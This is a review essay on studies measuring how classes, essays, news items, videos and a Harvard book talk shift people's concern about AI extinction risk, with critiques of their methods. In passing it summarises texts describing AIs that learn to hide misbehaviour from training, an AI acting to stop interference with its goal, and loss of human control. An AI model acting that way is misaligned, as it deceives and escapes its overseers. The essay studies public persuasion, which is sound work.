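A reader with the username Michaelos also noticed an error in the data. Three students in the 8:30 class had answered only the second survey, but the column for change listed their second answers, as if they had started from zero. Such errors can distort the average in a small class. If twenty students rate a danger from 0 to 10, seventeen don't change their ratings, and the other three are wrongly recorded as rising from 0 to 7, the average appears to rise by about one point.

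Anders corrected the table and credited Michaelos in the paper. The error came back in a later version, apparently because he had worked from an old copy, and he corrected it again. Some conclusions within the tables changed, but not the main ones, which were based on a table that excluded anyone who had answered only one survey.

### Where teaching becomes persuasion

The harshest critic in the thread thought Anders's methods could probably have convinced the students that AGI was the second coming of Christ. The critic complained that Anders had refuted only one side's claims, quoted no expert who disagreed with him, and given the students no time outside class to look for counterarguments.

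Another reader defended Anders, saying he was testing a method of persuasion, not the dangers of AI. Anders said the same and promised to make it clearer. In the early abstract, he wrote that his strategy was to get students "to come up with the ideas themselves". In the final abstract, he writes of "rational and non-rational methods of persuasion".

This defends the study better than it defends the teaching. A researcher may well want to know whether a one-sided lesson works, but the students had come to learn how to assess arguments, and their teacher was hiding his opinion and his purpose. His rule for assessing arguments made matters worse. A beginner who finds no flaw in a few hours has learned little about whether there is one. Readers of his paper, who had more time and no teacher in front of them, found a serious gap in step 13.

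Teachers can want students to reach a conclusion and still be teaching rather than persuading. A biology teacher presumably hopes that the class will end up believing in evolution. It is more useful to ask whether a method would work just as well for a false conclusion. An ominous film clip would work just as well, but asking "And how would the AI do that?" might not, because if nobody can think of an answer, the class has found a weak point in the argument. The proposed lesson on aliens would test all of Anders's methods together in this way. If it frightened students as much as the lesson on AGI did, that would suggest the methods work whether or not the threat is real.

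Students find it harder to give the expected answer when their teachers disagree, as they do in one Stanford course. Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and the epidemiologist Steve Luby developed a freshman course on pandemics, climate change, nuclear winter and AI. Their syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), set aside two discussion sections a week. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), the two disagree about AI. Luby seems to find the arguments for extinction risk persuasive and rearranged his AI lessons to show that the risks are imminent. Edwards considers climate change the bigger threat. Asked whether AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, he said "Not happening", because too many people will be involved for the next 20 or 30 years.

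The University of Chicago's course Are We Doomed? had a different guest expert each week, and Galchen attended it for *The New Yorker* in 2024. Like Anders, the course used films about catastrophe, in this case *Dr. Strangelove* and *Wall-E*. The students also read a report by the UN's climate panel and chapters of a philosopher's book on existential risk. The guest on AI was Geoffrey Hinton, who seemed certain that things would go terribly wrong. When a student asked about safeguards, his advice was to be seventy-six, which was his own age. With one guest a week, students could learn about many threats without hearing a range of opinions on each.

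Student groups have mixed teaching with recruitment more openly. Anchorage Daily News describes Stanford AI Alignment, whose founder, Gabriel Mukobi, planned to "funnel" promising students towards work on AI safety. The group ran a seminar for course credit and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. By mid-2023, a hundred students had completed its discussion programmes. Mukobi also wrote that the group would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". He wanted to protect its reputation, but those professors might have supplied the counterarguments that Anders's critics missed.

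### Evaluations of later courses

Very few courses have published before-and-after measures of students' beliefs about AI catastrophe. AI literacy courses do assess students twice, but on other subjects. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) asked students in the first and thirteenth weeks how confident they were in eight skills, and states that the answers are not causal evidence because there was no control group. *The World of AI* (2025), on a course for first-year engineers, reports that scores for responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5. Part of that rise may be due to the change of test, since the first score came from two multiple-choice questions, on topics such as bias in hiring, and the second from final presentations.

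Organisers of courses on AI safety itself tend to measure participation. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 50% of participants in a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact completed a project, up from 36% in the previous round, and that 67% attended the eighth session. Such figures help an organiser improve a course, but they don't measure whether participants left it more or less worried.

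The closest thing to a successor to Anders's surveys comes from Machine Learning Safety Scholars, an online summer programme that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 44 of the 63 graduates (70%) said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, while one said it had made them think it was less important.

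The graduates answered this question only at the end of the programme, so they had to judge for themselves how far their views had moved. The survey was anonymous, but to receive their last payment they had to confirm that they had completed it. Another 41 students had dropped out and are not in the figures. If the programme changed none of those students' minds, the share who came to think AI safety more important would be 44 of 104, or 42%. Nearly all the graduates had joined partly because the subject interested them, and the organisers had advertised largely through effective altruism groups and LessWrong, where concern about AI was already common. Some may have had little room to become more convinced.

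As teaching, though, the programme avoided several faults that Anders's critics had listed. Woodside wanted students to have time to think arguments through, because it is easy to just tell them that AI safety is important. Students had to write responses to their readings and name a strength and a weakness of each research paper. Woodside still thinks the programme should have included more counterarguments, and says he would now add Katja Grace's.

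## Essays, articles and videos

Anders chose the material, led the discussion and believed in the threat himself, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in his students came from the argument and how much from him. Essays, articles and videos are easier to study because each is the same for everyone who sees it, and researchers can assign them at random.

### Long essays and a placebo

In 2016 more than three thousand readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, volunteered for his experiment on the persuasiveness of essays about AI risk. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays they received. Four were about AI risk: a popular introduction from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's FAQ on superintelligence, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The placebo was an essay by Sean Carroll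 on whether people live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written theirs. Seventy percent finished the essay, and another 22% read at least half.

He chose his main measure in advance, which was the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.5 points. Differences among the four AI essays could have been due to chance, but the difference between those essays and the placebo was statistically significant, so some of the rise must have come from reading about AI risk in particular.

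The effect of the AI essays may have been less than 0.5, though. That figure is a before-and-after change, like the 0.8 in the lighthouse example, and nobody has yet subtracted the change that the essays didn't cause. It also seems to cover all five groups, including the roughly one in five readers who read about simulations. If those readers didn't change their answers, the others rose by about 0.6. If they rose by 0.3, as the lighthouse readers did, the others rose by 0.55, and the AI essays account for only 0.25 of that.

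Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument, again from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
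| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the rises were statistically significant. Readers were most doubtful about a jump to superintelligence within a year and about human-level AI this century, and Alexander notes that the argument doesn't strictly need either. Hostility, which is close to the step that Anders's critics attacked, rose by 0.4, and no step in the table rose more. The essays emphasized different steps, but he found little sign that any of them worked better on the steps it emphasized. He suspects that people who became more worried overall raised all their answers, but the data were too noisy for him to tell.

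A commenter who went through the data found four people who believed every step, giving the maximum score to human-level AI, its hostility and its victory, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. One question told people to assume that nobody makes any particular effort to prevent the outcome, so another commenter suggested that the four may have been unconcerned because they trusted that somebody will.

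Only about half the participants answered the questions before reading, because Alexander worried that people who remembered their first answer would know which number to raise. Both groups gave much the same answers afterwards. This is weak evidence against Dietterich's suspicion that asking about AI catastrophe promotes the idea, at least for this audience.

The placebo essay doesn't rule out politeness as an explanation. A commenter said readers could easily tell an essay on AI risk from the placebo, and wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the study. Alexander replied that readers kept asking him what their essay had to do with AI risk, so at least some of the placebo group hadn't realised what it was.

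The readers were also unusual. They visited a blog known for very long posts, 60% already had a fairly good knowledge of the debate over AI risk, and only 2% had never heard of it. Scores rose by 0.8 points among the 38% with "a little familiarity", which Alexander did not consider clearly different from 0.5. A random member of the public would have more to learn from the essays but might well stop after two paragraphs. One of Alexander's own readers stopped that early in Cantor's essay, which several commenters found dry and academic.

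Another reader gave up on Cantor's essay when he assumed she would object that a paperclip-making AI would surely see that paperclips are a stupid use of the world's resources. Having grown up on science fiction, she thought no such thing and felt patronised. Cantor answered that he had expected most readers to raise this objection, and dvd's students did raise something like it. A teacher can ask students what they think before responding, which a writer can't do in an essay.

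### News items and the case for video

People hear about AI risk more often from news than from long essays, which take more patience. The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to raise awareness of threats to humanity. Its *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study of news by Alexia Georgiadis, who worked with the organisation. She recruited ten groups of 50 people, some American and some Dutch, through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each group read one article or watched one video. Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

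Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Afterwards, an average of 40% added AI to their list or moved it up. The share ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten groups.

The study had no control group. News events can't have affected the results much, because people answered everything in one sitting. The demand effect is a more serious problem. One of the videos was a CNN item in which Stephen Hawking warns that AI could end the human race, and anyone asked to name three causes of extinction right after watching it would almost certainly think of AI. The 40% figure therefore partly reflects that people were paying attention.

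Johanna's master's thesis at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, has the control group that Georgiadis lacked. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three versions of an article about AI risk. All participants then rated the level of existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the most alarming version. Those readers were also only a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Johanna advises caution because this was her first such study and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, but the groups differed significantly on all of her measures of existential risk.

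In Georgiadis's study, videos raised the estimated chance of extinction by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. Women's estimates rose 4.3 points more than men's, and estimates from people with a bachelor's degree rose 3.0 points more than estimates from those with other levels of education. All three differences were statistically significant.

The result for video comes from comparing a few particular videos with a few particular articles. The videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTube star PewDiePie and, in CNN's item, Hawking. The articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox and *The Washington Post*. CNN's item did especially well, and readers of the Observatory's summary disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another doubted this and thought it might be because of James Barrat, a very smooth speaker who also appears in the item. If either is right, an article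 by the same person might have done well too. A fair test of the medium would show half the participants a video and give the other half its transcript.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. An article in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which called for AI development to be shut down, raised the estimated chance of extinction the most, by 11 points. A Fox News video raised the estimate by about 8 points and a Fox News article by about 4, but the article raised concern slightly more, by 0.9 points compared with 0.7. The second round therefore provides little evidence that videos generally have a larger effect than articles.

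Which items worked also depended on the measure. Another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, tied with the Fox article for last on estimated probability but raised concern by 1.3 points, almost twice as much as the Fox video. A campaigner choosing between that article and the video would first have to decide whether to aim for higher probability estimates or greater concern.

The Observatory attributes much of the variation to trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. *The Economist*'s group also had the largest share of participants who ranked AI higher than before among three causes of extinction, at 52%, compared with about 30% in the Fox groups. Trust may well matter, but the two *Time* articles differed by seven points on the estimated chance of extinction even though they came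 from the same magazine. The Fox video was also about the White House's response to concerns about AI rather than how AI might kill everyone.

Chance could also explain a lot of this. With 50 people in each group, the 22-point gap between 52% and 30% only just exceeds the margin of error of about 19 points. It is also the gap between the best and worst of seven items, which will look large even when it is mostly due to chance. When a commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* asked about the small sample, the Observatory replied that a small sample is enough when the change is large. That is a good defence of the overall rise, which rests on hundreds of people, but it doesn't support the ranking of the items.

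The same commenter warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory did not weight its sample to correct for this. A sample with more conservatives might have trusted Fox more and CNN less, and the order of the items could have been quite different.

The Existential Risk Observatory reports that longer articles raised awareness more often than short ones, and that longer videos did slightly better than short ones. An article in *The Washington Post* was an exception, doing much worse than a Salon article of about the same length. The Observatory says it needs more data. Alexander's experiment doesn't support writing at great length, since Cantor's essay was only slightly less persuasive than the others, and Cantor says it was about a fifth as long.

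### Asking people whether they have changed

One of the smallest studies in this literature has the most impressive result. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophe. They spent an average of three minutes reading and answering the questions. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71.

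Wilson asked people after the reading whether it had "impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", rather than measuring their concern before and after. The options were less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Of the 79%, about a third chose "slightly".

This kind of question tends to produce larger figures, partly because it counts any increase people notice. Suppose ten people rate their concern at 6 out of 10 and then read something. Eight feel a little more uneasy, but only two of them enough to change their rating to 7. Wilson's question would accurately show that 80% had become more concerned, while separate ratings before and after reading would just as accurately show an average rise of 0.2 points.

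The question also relies on memory. Most people have never rated their concern about AI, so they have no earlier rating to recall and may instead infer from an alarming text that they have become more concerned. Someone who was already very worried may choose "much more concerned" to show that they take the subject seriously, even though they might have rated their concern a 10 both before and after reading.

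Wilson's answer options were also unbalanced, with three of the five for more concern and one for less. A participant who answered at random just to collect the payment would have had a 60% chance of counting as more concerned. The 70% in Woodside's survey of graduates warrants the same caution.

Still, only 2% of Wilson's participants said they were less concerned, and a text that nearly four in five people call worrying very likely affected some of them. The study supports the modest claim that short texts can make people uneasy about AI. Wilson concludes that public perception is "highly tractable", but to show that, he would need to know how much people's attitudes changed and whether the change lasted.

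One of Wilson's four texts reported what experts fear, and another explained why an AI might take its goals literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The last told a story in which companies train away visible misbehaviour, which only teaches the AIs to hide it, and people gradually lose control. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". The story averaged 1.88, the text on experts' fears 1.52, the eight-year-old comparison 1.36 and the text on literal goals 1.24.

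With 25 readers per text, these differences could easily be due to chance. People also spent the longest on the story, over four minutes compared with a minute and a half on the experts. Wilson reports a medium effect size (Cohen's f = 0.228), which in his analysis measures how much the four groups differ from each other. He takes it to mean that the material had a moderate impact on concern, but it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern equally.

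Differences in effect between decent texts may be too small for most of these studies to detect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which began as Tabi Ward's honours thesis, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people each read a short story about a harm from AI, usually a present-day one. Every story raised concern, and stories about a single victim raised it slightly more than stories with statistics. That difference was statistically significant, but a study the size of Wilson's would almost certainly have missed it.

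### When people already know the outline

Participants in the Observatory's studies went from no information about AI risk to some. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking tried the harder task of adding detail about dangers already described to participants. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how 403 Americans rated their concern, from 0 to 4, about 16 possible problems with AI, including deepfakes, job losses and superintelligence. Everyone saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and 203 randomly chosen participants also saw a longer description with examples.

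The longer text on superintelligence described a billion AIs working together, each smarter than any human. According to the text, an AI told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from interfering, and a superintelligence that went out of control could end all life on Earth. Across all 16 problems, people who saw the longer texts were on average 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that was not statistically significant.

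The data don't quite support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. A rise of 0.14 is 3.5% of the distance from 0 to 4, and Alexander's half point is 5.6% of the distance from 1 to 10, so the two estimates are closer than "no difference" and "an effect" suggest. Clearer Thinking also had far fewer participants. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8, which seems reasonable on a five-point scale, the margin of error is about 0.16. The true effect could then be anywhere from zero to 0.3 points, and 0.3 points would be a larger share of the scale than Alexander found.

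The comparison group was also told about the risk. It read a one-sentence definition of superintelligence that mentioned an AI that could shape civilisation "in ways harmful to humanity", which could already have frightened anyone open to the idea. Most of the 16 problems had little to do with AGI, and 74% of participants claimed at least a moderate knowledge of AI. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of how a few more paragraphs affect people who already know the outline of the argument, but much weaker evidence of how the argument affects people hearing it for the first time.

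In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts read short pieces about AI safety. They generally liked the readings, especially an excerpt by Stuart Russell, but became only slightly more inclined to think that researchers should be concerned. The shift was too small to rule out chance.

The number of people who have never connected AI with extinction is also shrinking. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans name AI when asked for three likely causes of extinction, in a question that doesn't mention AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The post calls the method rough, and some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously. If the trend is real, an article that introduced the idea to nearly everyone in 2022 would now tell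 many readers something they already know, so an old result like Georgiadis's may not repeat at the same size.

### How long it lasts

Of these researchers, only Alexander followed up with his participants. After a month, their concern had fallen by about 0.2 points from its level just after the reading, and he estimates that about two-thirds of the original effect remained. Readers of all four AI essays were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Politeness should have faded by then, so it probably isn't the whole explanation, although some readers said they clearly remembered which essay they had been given.

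Cantor's readers lost more of their concern than readers of the other three essays. Alexander calls this noise, which is probably right, since the four essays' results did not otherwise differ.

A bigger problem is that more than a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey. A commenter counted 3,627 people in the first and 2,347 in the second. He suggested that people who found the subject nauseating had dropped out, and that their absence might explain the whole rise in concern. Alexander pointed out that the rise happened within the first survey, on a single day, so dropouts couldn't have caused it. But they could affect the estimate of how much of it lasted. If everyone who failed to return had lost the whole effect, only about 43% of it would be left (two-thirds of 65%). The true figure is probably closer to Alexander's two-thirds, since people also miss surveys for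 ordinary reasons. One commenter had skipped the second survey because he didn't visit the site very often.

The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants. Citing earlier research, it assumes that about half of such effects persist. In its 2021 review, it mentioned what may be the same research, which found that 15% to 20% of the readers of an opinion piece change their minds and that about half of those changes last. The Observatory had placed two articles in Dutch newspapers with a claimed readership of 1.2 million. Applying those rates to the full readership gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind, but this counts everyone who reads the newspapers as a reader of the articles, and most people skip most of a newspaper.

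None of these studies followed participants for more than a month, so they can't show whether an essay changes what someone thinks a year later. By then the reader will have seen hundreds of other things about AI, and any effect of a single essay would be very hard to find.

### The studies side by side

| Study | What people read or watched | Compared with | Measure | Result | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
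| Alexander, 2016 | One long essay | An unrelated essay, assigned by birth date | Concern, 1 to 10 | Up 0.5; significantly above the placebo group | About two-thirds left after a month |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | One article or video | Their own earlier answers | Chance of extinction by AI | 13.5% to 20.3% | Not measured |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | One article or video | Their own earlier answers | Chance of extinction; concern, 0 to 10 | Up 4 to 11 points; up 0.7 to 1.5 | Not measured |
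| Johanna | One article | A control group, assigned at random | Level of existential risk, 1 to 7 | 9% chose the top rating after the most alarming version, 2% in the control group | Not measured |
| Wilson | One short text; about three minutes with the questions | Nothing; people judged their own change | More or less concerned | 79% more concerned | Not measured |
| Travis M. | Longer descriptions of 16 problems | One-sentence definitions, assigned at random | Concern, 0 to 4 | 0.14 higher, not significant | Not measured |

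Alexander's row and the Observatory's from April 2023 are the easiest to compare because both measured concern on nearly the same scale. The Observatory's seven items raised concern by 1.2 points on average, more than twice as much as Alexander's essays did, although a news item takes far less effort to read than a long essay. Differences in audience and timing may explain this better than length does. Most of Alexander's readers already knew the arguments, and his average seems to include people who read about something else. The Observatory's participants were mostly new to the subject, and in April 2023 there was a sudden surge of news about AI.

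### Books, films and YouTube

Books and films are harder to test than articles, because they take hours and a researcher can't make anyone finish them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied the Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it measured the effect of a talk and a discussion rather than of reading the book. A researcher could test a book by offering free copies to a random half of a group of volunteers, then comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who never opened the book, with everyone who didn't. Comparing readers with non-readers would bring back the problem of self-selection.

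There is plenty of data on online videos, but it is mostly about viewing. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, made a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could overtake people within a few years. That video and a later one about the time Elon Musk's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" each drew over a million views. The organisation spent between 11 and 39 cents for each hour of someone's attention. The average viewer watched only about a third of a video.

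That last figure matters when applying the Observatory's results to YouTube. Its participants had agreed to take a paid survey, whereas YouTube viewers can leave whenever they find something better to watch. If a video spends its first ten minutes on how fast AI is improving and only then explains why it might be dangerous, many viewers will have left before the argument begins. Those who stay to the end probably found it convincing from the start.

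80,000 Hours acknowledges that view counts don't show what effect its videos have. It calls the value of an hour of viewing "genuinely uncertain", partly because YouTube viewers are much less likely than readers of its website to be the people it wants to reach. In a discussion with readers, its head of video said that it had not yet settled on a final measure of success for the video programme, and called the programme's impact "the biggest open question for our team right now".

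## Prior knowledge, counterarguments and whether people respond to the argument itself

A text can make people more worried about AI without its argument convincing them. It might remind them of a film, or give them a number to repeat. Researchers can test whether people are responding to the argument itself. If they are, people who already know the argument should change their views less, because they have already taken it into account. A good argument should change people's views more than a bad one. And if an argument raises people's estimate of the risk, pointing out a serious flaw in the argument should bring the estimate back down.

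### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk by Nate Soares at Harvard University. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then talked with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

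Kestin wanted the conversation to include counterarguments as well as arguments, and had collected objections from colleagues beforehand. For example, he asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data and so may be better at interpreting what people want. Dvd's students had made a similar point about the paperclip maximizer.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer the second time, six a lower one and 54 the same one. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who expects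 governments to step in could choose a high answer and still be fairly hopeful.

The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the talk look three times as effective as the mean does. The difference comes from the answer format. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. That answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range after it, and the median could not land between 50% and 70%. If 44 people were already above 60%, one listener going from 59% to 61% would have been enough to move it.

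In the mean, that listener also counts as a rise of 20 points, and someone who went from 61% to 79% counts as no change. But such errors partly cancel out over 89 people, so the mean rise of 6.4 points is a better summary.

People who had known less about the subject moved more:

| Heard or read about the risk before | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
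| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and moved up.)

We would expect this if the audience was weighing the argument, since the self-described experts had presumably heard most of it before and had little reason to change their minds. But people who know little about a subject may defer more readily to a confident speaker, which would produce the same results. Alexander found no clear difference of this kind among his blog readers in 2016.

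Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just spent an hour hearing surprising things might decide that they had known only "a little", while someone who heard nothing new would be more likely to answer "a great deal". This could produce part of the pattern even if both had known the same amount beforehand.

Kestin and Soares find the experts' reversal noteworthy, and suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. But only two experts changed their views, and the reversal could easily be luck, just as two coin flips both come up tails a quarter of the time.

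The audience's average confidence in their own estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and by 0.80 among those who had known a little beforehand. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that they were updating their beliefs. I would expect the same from people who had simply adopted the speaker's confidence. A newcomer who learns in one evening of a serious argument and serious objections to it might reasonably become less sure.

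### What 3,734 to 1 means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. It compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers. In the first, people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down, so any particular sequence of 35 moves has a probability of (1/2)³⁵. In the second, each of them has a 29 in 35 chance of going up, or 83%, which is the share who actually did. Dividing the probability of the observed moves in the second explanation by their probability in the first gives:

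(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Among the people who had known a little, all nine changes were upward, so the same calculation gives 1 ÷ (1/2)⁹, or 512 to 1.

These ratios somewhat overstate the evidence, because they use 83%, the percentage that best fits the results. Someone who had considered every percentage equally likely beforehand would get a ratio of about 590 to 1 for the whole audience, which is still very strong evidence against chance.

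The split of 29 up and 6 down isn't evidence against politeness, because an audience that wants to please the speaker will also move up far more often than down. Real persuasion and this demand effect predict the same pattern, so a more lopsided split would only show more clearly that something had pushed people upwards. A second survey a month later, like Alexander's, would have helped to distinguish this effect from persuasion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers, and that anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it.

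Soares was the speaker and one of the two researchers, and the other researcher was on stage with him. They were evaluating their own event. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an independent evaluation would be more reassuring.

The audience was also self-selected, and its high starting estimates are one sign of this. Another is that 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 73% agreed strongly. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Opinions may have changed in the two years between the surveys, but the people at the talk were probably unusual even for Harvard.

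Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If the talk had not changed any of their views, the mean rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be 4.4 points, instead of the 6.4 points measured among those who answered both.

### An argument about music

Arguments appeared much less persuasive in a study that had no speaker. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public in 2024, with about 570 participants in total and 500 in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

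In the main poll of 500 people, 100 (20%) raised their estimate, 75 (15%) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 points, a fifth of the rise in the Harvard study. Under the formula from that study, 100 rises and 75 falls give a likelihood ratio of only about 6 to 1. The arguments quite possibly had no effect on average.

AI Impacts also deliberately included a fake among the eleven texts. It introduced the fake, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text only argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it should have scored badly if people respond to reasons. All eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, so its lead over the lower-rated texts was small, but AI Impacts took the result as evidence against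 the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

That seems a little too pessimistic. The text may well have been a compelling argument that AI will matter for music, and some participants may have rated it on that basis. It was third worst at raising estimates of catastrophe, and the real arguments that AI Impacts considered weakest also did roughly worst. One of these was that AI will have very large impacts and that large impacts generally bring large risks. So the changes in people's estimates followed the quality of the arguments to some extent, even if their ratings did not.

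The ranking is very uncertain either way. Five hundred people divided among eleven texts is about 45 per text, and if a fifth of them raised their estimates, each text's result depends on about nine people.

With that caution, the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a copy of the wiki page the polls were started for, sets them out. One is that people who agree about what is good in today's world could make very different choices if AI gave them far more power, and some of those choices would be catastrophic by everyone else's standards. Another is that AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands. A third is that events could move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or species raised estimates less.

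The argument from expert opinion did worst, behind even the music. This surprised AI Impacts, since campaigners use it constantly. But in the version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the typical expert often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Anyone who started at 24% and moved towards an expert estimate of 5% would have lowered their own.

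A commenter on the AI Impacts post offered this explanation. Nobody has tested it, but if true, it would mean that an apparent failure to listen was one of the better signs that people were paying attention. A researcher could test it by giving some participants the experts' numbers and telling others only that many experts are worried. If the commenter is right, the first group's estimates should fall and the second group's should not.

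Other answers are harder to make sense of. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and explained that some people feel AI could turn out badly but most expect it to be good.

### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Some of the movement in these polls came from how participants entered their answers, not from the arguments. AI Impacts had participants type their estimate into a box, set it with a slider, or press a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Someone who sets the slider to 30% and doesn't remember it may set it to 34% after reading, without having changed their mind.

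These slips should roughly cancel out in the average, but they make it look as if more people responded to the text than did, and make a small real effect harder to see.

Buttons should miss some changes, because a rise from 6% to 24% stays within one range. AI Impacts therefore expected fewer changes with buttons than with text boxes, but was surprised to find about as many.

Buttons also produced substantially lower estimates before respondents had read anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If he is right, the list of options at Harvard may have had the opposite effect, because it had one option below 5% and four at 40% or above. Any such effect would matter more for how high the audience's estimates were than for how much they rose, because the list was the same both times.

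Researchers also have to convert the range on each button into a single number before they can calculate a mean. Kestin and Soares used midpoints, so they would have counted 5–25% as 15%. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which is √(5 × 25), or about 11%. A participant who moves from 1–5% to 5–25% goes up 12 points with the first method and about 9 with the second. When the whole effect is 1.3 points, choices like this can change the result noticeably.

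### When the other side gets a hearing

When AI Impacts ran polls that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates had still called the argument fairly compelling. In two other rounds, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments and estimates rose overall.

Only 40 people took part, but the Harvard formula gives a ratio of about 39 to 1 in favour of a downward tendency. This is stronger evidence than the main poll of 500 people gives for a rise. However, AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random within one poll, so the rounds may have differed in other ways.

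The fall may not be backlash, since people who read arguments for both conclusions can lower their estimates without defying anyone. But it is odd that estimates fell below where they started. Suppose a reader begins at 20%, then reads a new argument for danger and an objection that completely refutes it. The reader should return to 20%, because a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it.

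A more charitable reading is that most participants had probably never thought hard about their first number, and an objection may have weakened whatever vague reason they had for it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and yet do not dominate them. A reader who had said 20% simply because they expect AI to be very clever now has a reason to say less, whatever they think of the argument printed above the objection.

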